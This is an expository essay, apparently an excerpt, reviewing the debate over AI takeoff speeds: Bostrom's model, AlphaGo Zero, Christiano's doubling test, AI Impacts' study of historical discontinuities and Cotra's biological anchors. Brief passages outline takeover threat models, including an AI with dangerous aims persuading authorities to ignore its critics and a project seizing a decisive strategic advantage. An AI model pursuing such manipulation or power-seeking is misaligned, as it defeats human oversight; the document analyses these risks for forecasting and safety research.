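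The philosopher Toby Ord later described the whole range with a single exponent. If ability, *I*, grows at a rate proportional to *I* raised to that exponent, an exponent of 0 gives linear growth and an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. In Bostrom's terms, when effort is proportional to ability, even a slight but lasting fall in recalcitrance as ability rises pushes the exponent above 1. Real systems would reach some physical limit first, so the infinity means only that the formula stops applying.

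### Why Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall around human level. Researchers might have everything except one crucial insight, and finding it could take their system from below human level to far above it. Or a system might contain both specialised methods and a general reasoner. While the general reasoner is weaker, improving it makes no visible difference. Once it overtakes the specialised methods, the whole system starts improving at the reasoner's pace, even if nobody is working any harder. A new AI might also improve quickly by reading the internet or running on much more hardware.

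He expected effort to rise as well, first because success would attract investors and later because the system would do most of the work itself. He therefore thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than one lasting minutes to years. The speed of a takeoff would affect how people could respond. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and train new experts. Over months or years, they would have to use the institutions they already had, and over hours they could do little more than carry out existing plans.

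Grace was not persuaded, arguing in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* that developers would probably have used any cheap hardware and available text on the way to human level, so neither would be left to cause a jump. She was right about text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet while those models were still well below human level at most work. She also observed that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom did not estimate how much effort would rise or how much an AI would need before it could drive its own progress.

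### What data could decide between the curves

After a tenth of a year, the three curves in the table differ by about 1%. No measure of intelligence is that precise, so a record of early progress could fit all three. A longer record alone would not show which curve is right, because rapid progress can come from more effort or an easier problem.

To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to measure ability, human effort, the AI's own contribution and computing power separately, over a wide range of ability. They could then check whether the same amount of effort produces more or less progress as systems improve. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* shows why chip prices don't settle this. Costs tend to fall as an industry's total production grows, and chip production has grown exponentially. The steady fall in chip prices may therefore reflect rapidly growing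 effort, and some of the fall comes from progress in other industries.

Grace looked at renewable energy as a possible test of how funding affects progress. Public research funding rose steeply around 1980, but she saw surprisingly little relation between it and the measures of technical progress she could find. She also suggested measuring how research output changes when a field adds researchers, and what share of its inputs an organisation produces itself.

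Whether growth looks linear also depends on the unit. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line, so two people could look at the same AI and disagree about whether its growth was linear. The next round of the dispute was about the board game Go, which did have a standard unit, the Elo rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in favor of the higher-rated player, anywhere on the scale.

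### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to nil. Before that match, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of a program beating a professional at about 30%. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind first trained the system on human games and then had it play against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network for both jobs and learned without human games. It started from random play, and the network learned from the search which moves worked.

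DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739. An intermediate version called Master reached 4,858. AlphaGo Zero overtook the Lee version after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185. Its 1,446-point lead over the Lee version corresponds to odds of about 4,000 to one of winning a game between them.

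During the match with Lee, Yudkowsky had already suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that human experts might think a game against a superhuman machine was even until the machine won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss partly invalidated the post.

Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero was stronger. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he recalled that Hanson had given more weight to accumulated content than to architecture. AlphaGo Zero's designers discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and the program played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many firms, but a single laboratory had moved ahead with a simple design. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, although no program was redesigning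 itself. Yudkowsky had not predicted this and said he would have lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

The result counts against the idea that a machine needs a large store of human knowledge to master a difficult subject. It is weaker evidence about the number of firms. Yudkowsky himself mentioned that DeepMind used residual networks, a published technique, and Google's own specialised chips. DeepMind had combined these better than anyone else, but it had drawn on work done elsewhere.

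### Hanson's reply

Hanson's *How Different AGI Software* had answered an earlier version of the argument. He compared a Go program to a firm's product and AGI to a whole nation. A small, secretive team can sometimes improve one product dramatically, but a nation's output depends on so many products that no single innovation changes it much. A nation that stopped sharing with others would also hurt itself. An AGI would need to handle nearly every mental task in the economy, so Hanson expected many teams to contribute to it. He asked Yudkowsky's side for a dataset of software innovations showing that some kinds of AI advance in larger jumps.

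In October 2017 he added that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more of these and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected AGI to do the same. He thought reaching it might take centuries at past rates of progress. Progress since then has made that estimate very hard to defend, but his narrower point about AlphaGo Zero was fair, because Go has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, so a program can produce unlimited practice games at no risk. Yudkowsky had acknowledged this, but replied that people had the same information and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

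Gradualists later made a different objection, that the jump is smaller after accounting for DeepMind's spending. Hobbyists and small academic teams had written most of the earlier Go programs. When a company with Google's resources enters such a field, its spending can produce years of ordinary progress at once. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power rose sharply, which can produce a jump even if recalcitrance stays the same.

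AlphaGo Zero's short training time does not reflect much of this spending. The program needed only four of Google's chips to play a match, but DeepMind reported that it played 4.9 million training games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one four-chip machine would need about 12 years to play them all, so finishing in three days would take roughly 1,500 machines. That much hardware explains some of the speed, but not how the program succeeded with a simpler design and no human games. It also suggests that such jumps are most likely in neglected fields, where a rich company can suddenly outspend everyone else, and less likely where the largest companies already compete.

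In the discussion of Hanson's reply, a reader asked what evidence would make a foom more likely. Another reader suggested a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, and said AlphaGo Zero was only one data point. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would matter most.

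## Christiano's 2018 case for continuous takeoff

On 24 February 2018, four months after Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View. He agreed with Hanson that powerful AI would arrive gradually, but disagreed with many of the claims Hanson used to support this view. He thought the question of whether an AGI had to be a messy collection of many parts distracted from a simpler argument.

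### The doubling test

Christiano's test is whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano described the opposing view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

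One reader at first thought the test was true by definition. If output doubles during 2040 and did not fall in the three years before, it has also at least doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040. The test is a prediction only if the four-year period ends before the one-year period begins.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long past doublings of world output took. The first since the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the following ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Since then doublings have taken 20 years or more. The sharpest drop, from 600 years to 200, cut the doubling time to a third, whereas a fast takeoff by Christiano's test would cut it from more than four years to one. He later said he had meant the threshold to be faster than historical precedent, though the agricultural revolution, sped up 10,000 times, would probably be similar.

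For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched the historical record for a time when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The centuries after 1300 came close. Output doubled in 300 years but had not doubled over the preceding 1,200. However, it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline, so the case does not technically count.

### Slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

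Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. The second is that this AGI would have almost the same effects, including economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the dispute is mostly about the second. A computer chip that is 5% slower than the best one can do nearly all the same work, but a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river carries no traffic. Christiano thought technologies had usually behaved like the chip. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception, and wrote that he would be fairly persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as those for a jump in explosives had been.

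If Christiano is right, a "slow" takeoff brings more change sooner than a sudden one. For example, if superintelligence arrives in 2040, a sudden takeoff might leave the world of 2038 looking much like that of 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On Christiano's view, weaker systems would already have transformed the economy by then. This comparison assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, and Yudkowsky later objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later.

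Christiano thought that even a slow takeoff might last only a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

### His answers to the arguments for a jump

Christiano then considered the reasons people had given for expecting a jump anyway. He found the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans the strongest, but discounted it because evolution had not been selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over the same list of reasons.

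AI might stay weak until somebody finds one crucial idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology. He considered AI applications the closest analogy to AGI, and they had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked the other side for its best historical examples of the pattern.

One reader suggested looking for jumps in algorithms, where a new method can change how fast the work grows with problem size. Finding duplicates in a list of a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting the list first takes about 20 million. Christiano replied that he knew of no such jump with a significant economic effect. He said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that he would change his mind a good deal if they were common. The reader had no economically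 important example, and thought these jumps were rare in problems many people cared about but fairly common in neglected ones.

Another argument is that AI will cross a *universality threshold*, beyond which a system can keep learning on its own until it reaches any level of ability. Someone who pictures AI as a handicapped human whose handicap is shrinking will expect a sudden change when the handicap reaches zero. Christiano answered that designers try to make every system as useful as possible. If universality is so valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal AIs will be weak. He thought researchers could already build one, but that it would be too slow to be worth the trouble. He gave no reasons for this, and his argument did not depend on it. Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first universal systems would be weak, but saw no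 reason why they should stay weak for years.

Understanding might also "click", meaning that a system might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding almost everything, because facts about the world are connected. Christiano did not really answer this argument, writing that he did not yet understand it and was unsure whether there was anything in it. One reader, who was used to things clicking, ended up less convinced of a continuous takeoff than before.

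Companies take years to fit today's AI into their work, but a very powerful AI might take little time to deploy, so output could jump when it arrives. Christiano expected systems in between that would take an intermediate time to deploy. This is reasonable for delays that better AI can shorten, such as adapting software to a particular office, but not for a licensing rule that takes two years however good the product is.

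Christiano responded similarly to the argument from recursive self-improvement, saying that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. In the terms of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, AI research should speed up noticeably before *k* reaches 1. But we can't infer from the order of these stages how long each will last. If *k* takes five years to rise from 0.5 to 1, the world will see the effects of mediocre self-improvement, but if the rise takes a weekend, the mediocre AI will be superseded before it affects anyone.

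A jump could also come from a single large training run that produces a far stronger system. Christiano replied that if somebody can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worth it for somebody else to spend $5 billion six months earlier on one that could merely transform the world. The earlier investor would collect six months of enormous profits. The same applies to weapons, since a rival could have spent less, gained a large military advantage sooner, and used it to seize the later project's assets.

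The last argument concerns full automation. If AI does 99% of a job instantly and a person does the remaining 1%, removing the person seems to take away the only limit on speed. Christiano expected people to be contributing only modestly to output by the time they were removed. Suppose an AI could draft contracts in a minute, but a lawyer's check made each one take a day. A firm would start sending out the less important contracts unchecked well before the AI's drafts were as good as the lawyer's. By the time the firm stopped checking any contracts, the checks would be delaying little of the work. Christiano's reply fails if the law requires a lawyer's signature until the rule changes for everyone at once.

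Christiano also considered whether these arguments might add up even if none was convincing alone. He thought they didn't, because each was consistent with continuous change and so did not undermine that hypothesis at all. This inference is too quick, because evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favor one. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of a fast takeoff and meets five independent arguments, each 1.3 times as likely to look this good if takeoff is fast as if it is not. The probability then rises to about 29%. The arguments overlap, so the real effect would be smaller, but not zero.

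### Investment and competition

Several of Christiano's answers depend on many people already spending heavily on AI. Designers get universality early only if they are competing to build the most useful system. Somebody trains the $5 billion model only if investors can see what it will be worth. Firms stop checking an AI's work at an early stage only if rivals would otherwise undercut them. His answers on deployment and self-improvement depend less on this spending, since they mainly assume intermediate systems will exist.

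Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to invest accordingly. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he said a technology is easier to improve when little money has gone into it. He put spending in 2021 at perhaps $1 billion a year and expected it to grow until it was limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people. On this view, nobody could jump ahead in a large industry the way DeepMind had in Go.

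Heavy spending does not guarantee that rivals stay level. One reader of the essay pointed out that a group might get significantly ahead and, with good reason, keep its methods secret. The argument about training runs also assumes that investors can predict what half the money will buy. If nobody knows whether a $5 billion model will transform the world or only write better advertisements, investors may not fund it until a cheaper system has produced an exciting result.

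Christiano also posted a shorter version of the argument on a discussion forum, partly to draw out the other side's main reasons, which he suspected he had missed or stated badly. A commenter describing the position at MIRI said the disagreement was less about months or years than about whether there would be a "proto-AGI" nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important ability. Another commenter argued that a slow takeoff might be more dangerous in one respect. A safe AI in a fast takeoff would have to be strong enough to stop humans from building an unsafe one, while in a slow takeoff it might have to compete with unsafe superintelligences that others had already deployed. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

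### Grace's list, and continuous versus slow

Grace published *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) on the same day as Christiano's essay. She complained that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She was interested in whether AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought such a takeover was possible without a jump in progress but less likely, so she collected the reasons to expect a jump.

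In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts started from the rate of large jumps across all technologies, which it considered extremely low, and asked whether anything about AI justified a higher estimate. It found none of the arguments compelling but treated the question as open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

AI Impacts has to judge which past trend to extrapolate when it measures a jump. Christiano's test doesn't require that choice, but it measures growth in world output rather than jumps in particular technologies. A program can gain ten years of progress at Go overnight without affecting world output. Growth can also speed up enough to fail his test even if no technology jumps.

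For example, if the growth rate of the world economy starts at 3% and doubles every year, it rises to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 48% year, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output grows by only 76% in the four years before the 192% year (3%, 3%, 12% and 48%). That takeoff is fast, even though the growth rate rises in a simple, regular pattern in both cases.

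Later writers made this distinction explicit. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) separates continuous progress from slow progress, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) separates a jump from fast but continuous progress. The 2020 post also connects the distinction to a change in the case for AI as an existential risk, since older versions of that case relied on an extremely fast intelligence explosion in a single "seed AI", a first system that improves itself.

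A commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argued that most serious flaws in an AGI would probably be easy to notice, because the system would not work or would be obviously misaligned, but that others might look trivial when introduced. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of that choice. A continuous takeoff gives developers more chances to find flaws, but they can still miss one that causes no trouble in weaker systems.

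### Whether world output is the right measure

Kokotajlo objected to using GDP as the test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cared most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. World output might not start to grow faster until years later. AI progress would cause both events, but they might require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time to occur once those abilities existed. Kokotajlo thought anyone who expected the two events to coincide had to show why.

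He suggested several ways the point of no return could come first. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a political faction could afford a single brilliant AI adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run. Seizing power might also take less time than building new factories, which takes years. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. An AI with dangerous aims might not need to seize power at first if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who were worried about it.

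Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. Growth did not speed up greatly until about 1850.

A commenter disputed this example with population figures. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was fast for the time. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. The commenter concluded that growth was already unusual before 1700, especially in the countries doing the conquering. Kokotajlo preferred figures for world output, which showed several earlier periods of faster growth, but accepted that the example supported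 his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced country was a better measure than world output.

The reply weakens the precedent but not the general objection, because an AI that takes over through politics does not have to raise output first, regardless of what happened in 1700. Kokotajlo claimed that the point of no return was only loosely linked to economic growth, not that it must come early.

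Large differences in technology can also produce only small differences in world output. Another critic imagined AI making half of the goods people buy extremely cheap while the prices of the other half hardly changed. If half of a $100 basket becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs about $50. The second AI is much better at its work, but measured output is only about 10% higher. Tom Davidson, who later modelled takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, therefore separated how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its effects on the world grow.

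### How likely Christiano thought a fast takeoff was

When he wrote the essay, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 30%, and Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* still gives his estimate as about one in three. He gave a lower probability, perhaps 10–20%, to anything as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined.

He later raised the first figure to 40–50%, in reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. That post pointed out that AI might improve steadily for years yet remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it became transformative. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output.

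If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to equal human output, which with ordinary growth is enough to double the total, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Total output has risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, apart from ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast.

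Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. People and AI can produce more together than separately, and doubling the number of AI researchers does not double research if they share the same computers. Takeoff could be faster, however, if AI worked mainly on improving AI. It could then speed up its own progress once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

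Most of the probability he added was for takeoffs close to the boundary, and his estimate for the most abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, the takeoff would very likely be slow by his test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AGI.

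## AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in technology

Christiano's case for continuous takeoff relied on the history of technology, in which he thought large jumps were rare. AI Impacts had been looking for such jumps since 2015. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) presents the data, which Grace, Kokotajlo and two colleagues last revised substantially in April 2020. Grace summarised the findings that month in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

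AI Impacts (2019) reports that its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for abrupt graphs. About fifty of them remained unexamined or unfinished. For the others, the researchers looked for something measurable with a historical record, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day.

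### Counting the years

To measure a jump, the researchers decided whether the earlier records fitted a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated the average rate of progress. They then worked out how long the new advance would have taken at that rate and subtracted the time it actually took. In AI Impacts' example, progress has averaged two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new development reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

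A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. A jump is also *robust* if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend. This condition matters because many historical records are sparse or noisy. The record of book production in Europe, for instance, has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

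The result can depend heavily on the choice of curve. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and a curve that allows for this puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

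AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosive power of one kilogram of each. This figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, it reached about 4,500 with the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would need about 5,600 years at that pace. Using its exact data, AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate was still more than 3,000 years with a linear trend, or with an exponential trend that excluded early gunpowder.

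Nuclear weapons did not clearly lower the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The same energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, because the price of a nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral questioning the pilot before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements there. However, cost per ton was not the only thing that mattered in war, since one aircraft could now destroy a city.

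AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this explanation has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's nuclear-pile analogy. Late discovery also played a part. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it could, so the idea was apparently already worth pursuing when physicists found it.

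AI Impacts found no jump from penicillin in any of its data, although the drug looked just as sudden. It examined syphilis in the United States, one of penicillin's main early uses. Deaths fell quickly around the time the drug arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before it could have been in wide use. Neither deaths nor cases were ever ten years ahead of trend. For patients who took the full treatment, the previous drug seems to have worked nearly as well, though it was much more unpleasant. Treatment had already been improving rapidly, since not long before, doctors had relied on mercury and had begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

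Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years. The best chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, a neural network that made far fewer errors than earlier entries in an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend. That is weak evidence of continuity, because the contest had been running for just two years.

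### The ten large jumps

AI Impacts reports 21 case studies covering 38 trends, while Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in others. The larger differences between totals come from counting different things. The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years but only 63 events that caused them, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten events caused large robust jumps, five caused moderate robust ones, and 48 caused only jumps that were not robust. The main page combines the last two groups into 53 "smaller or less robust" cases. The count also grew during the project, partly because more systematic methods picked up jumps that did not look remarkable on a graph.

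The five moderate events in AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) are the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The ten large events are below, and most of the explanations given for them are Grace's tentative suggestions.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Suggested explanation |
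|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of much faster growth |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A new technology replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed; one promoter kept trying |
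| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Parisians, at the expense of accuracy and payload |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory; a very valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
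| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can lead to a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Grace thought an observer could have predicted the similar jump in missiles by watching rockets get faster, since a missile must travel extremely fast to coast across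 an ocean.

Jumps were more common in features that were not the whole point of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace had checked this pattern only quickly, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come.

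### The selection problem and Sempere's base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. This share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose cases that somebody already thought were sudden. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

Two of the study's averages also lead to very different forecasts. Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which would give AI about a 1% chance of such a jump in any given decade. But they accounted for about 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human level, during a jump. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

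Academic researchers had been more sceptical. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concluded that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance, and cited studies in which technologies improved exponentially over the long run. But a technology can follow an exponential trend over the long run and still improve unevenly along the way. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. They tracked the best products on 29 measures and looked for gains of more than about 26% between one observation and the next. Of the bursts of such gains, 78% lasted only one year. These steps are far smaller than AI Impacts' jumps, however. If a component doubles in performance every four years, a 26% gain is only 16 months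 of progress.

In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24%. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust jump, which gives 8%, and he rounded this to 10%. He raised the figure to 30% for AI, but admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment.

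Sempere's sample is less biased, but his judgments are more subjective. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists in the comments and found eight cases on both. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. That suggested his guess of a third was slightly low. But the researcher noted that some of the entries were whole fields, such as robotics. A field can easily contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in any single technology. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to correct his estimate.

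When Sempere raised the 24% figure again in a later discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted it as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology has a jump at some point in its history. But he put the chance of the disputed jump in AI well below 5%, setting aside the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong. That jump would have to come around human level and be far larger than most of Sempere's examples. Shah also thought people had probably found most of the easy improvements in sixty years of work on AI, and he saw nothing in the field comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons.

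Shah's point about timing is sound, since a jump at one particular stage must be less likely than a jump at some stage. The comparison with physics is more open to dispute. *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* says Shah thought Yudkowsky might see general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do. Someone with that view has little reason to base a forecast on the average technology.

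### How each side can use the results

Gradualists can point out that even a search for jumps found only ten clear, large ones, many in measures of little practical importance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the study in arguing that large jumps are rare where many people are working hard on a problem. Such work has many parts, it argues, so after a breakthrough in one, the others still limit overall progress. The paper allows that a big enough paradigm shift could break the pattern. The argument is plausible, but the AI Impacts study did not test it, and Grace listed the effect of effort on jumps among the questions still to answer.

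People who expect a sudden takeoff can point to nuclear weapons, or to aircraft, which improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. AI might likewise improve for years before it becomes general enough to replace people, and then overtake them by a wide margin. A gradualist could answer that anyone watching aircraft improve would have seen the jump coming. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replies that progress often looks smooth only in retrospect, once people know what they should have been measuring.

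Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. A sudden tenfold improvement equals 33 years of progress for a technology whose performance doubles every ten years, but only a little more than three years for one that doubles every year. At the faster rate, a 100-year jump would require a roughly 10³⁰-fold improvement. AI could therefore make a leap large enough to give one project a decisive strategic advantage without producing even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition.

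One of Sempere's readers thought the distinction was nearly useless for judging risk, because enough research after the fact can make almost anything look continuous. The reader suggested asking how sudden a development was for the people it affected, such as the Aztecs, who encountered large European ships without having seen shipbuilders gradually improve them.

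## Open Philanthropy's forecasting reports of 2020 and 2021

Christiano's argument for gradual progress did not include a date for AGI. In 2020 and 2021, staff at Open Philanthropy published several reports in which they tried to estimate the dates of transformative AI (TAI) and of the economic growth it might cause. The best known, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model. The report grew out of discussions with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but the conclusions are Cotra's own.

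Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. She then lowered that number year by year to account for better algorithms, projected how many operations the largest buyer could afford each year, and looked for the year when that buyer could afford enough to train the model.

### Six comparisons with biology

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra took six estimates from biology, which she called anchors.

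The simplest estimate starts from a human lifetime. Cotra put the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which makes 10²⁴ operations. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for instance, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. This gave a median of 10²⁷ operations, which rose to 10²⁸ when she assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

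The largest anchor is the total computation performed by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and assumed that 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over the about 10¹⁶ seconds that nervous systems have existed.

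The other four anchors start from a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per *subjective second*, the time it needs to process what a person processes in one second. This is about ten times Cotra's figure for the brain. The cost of training it is then:

training operations = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model has. Three of the anchors assume about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is typical for a neural network that uses this much computation. The genome anchor assumes only 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome.

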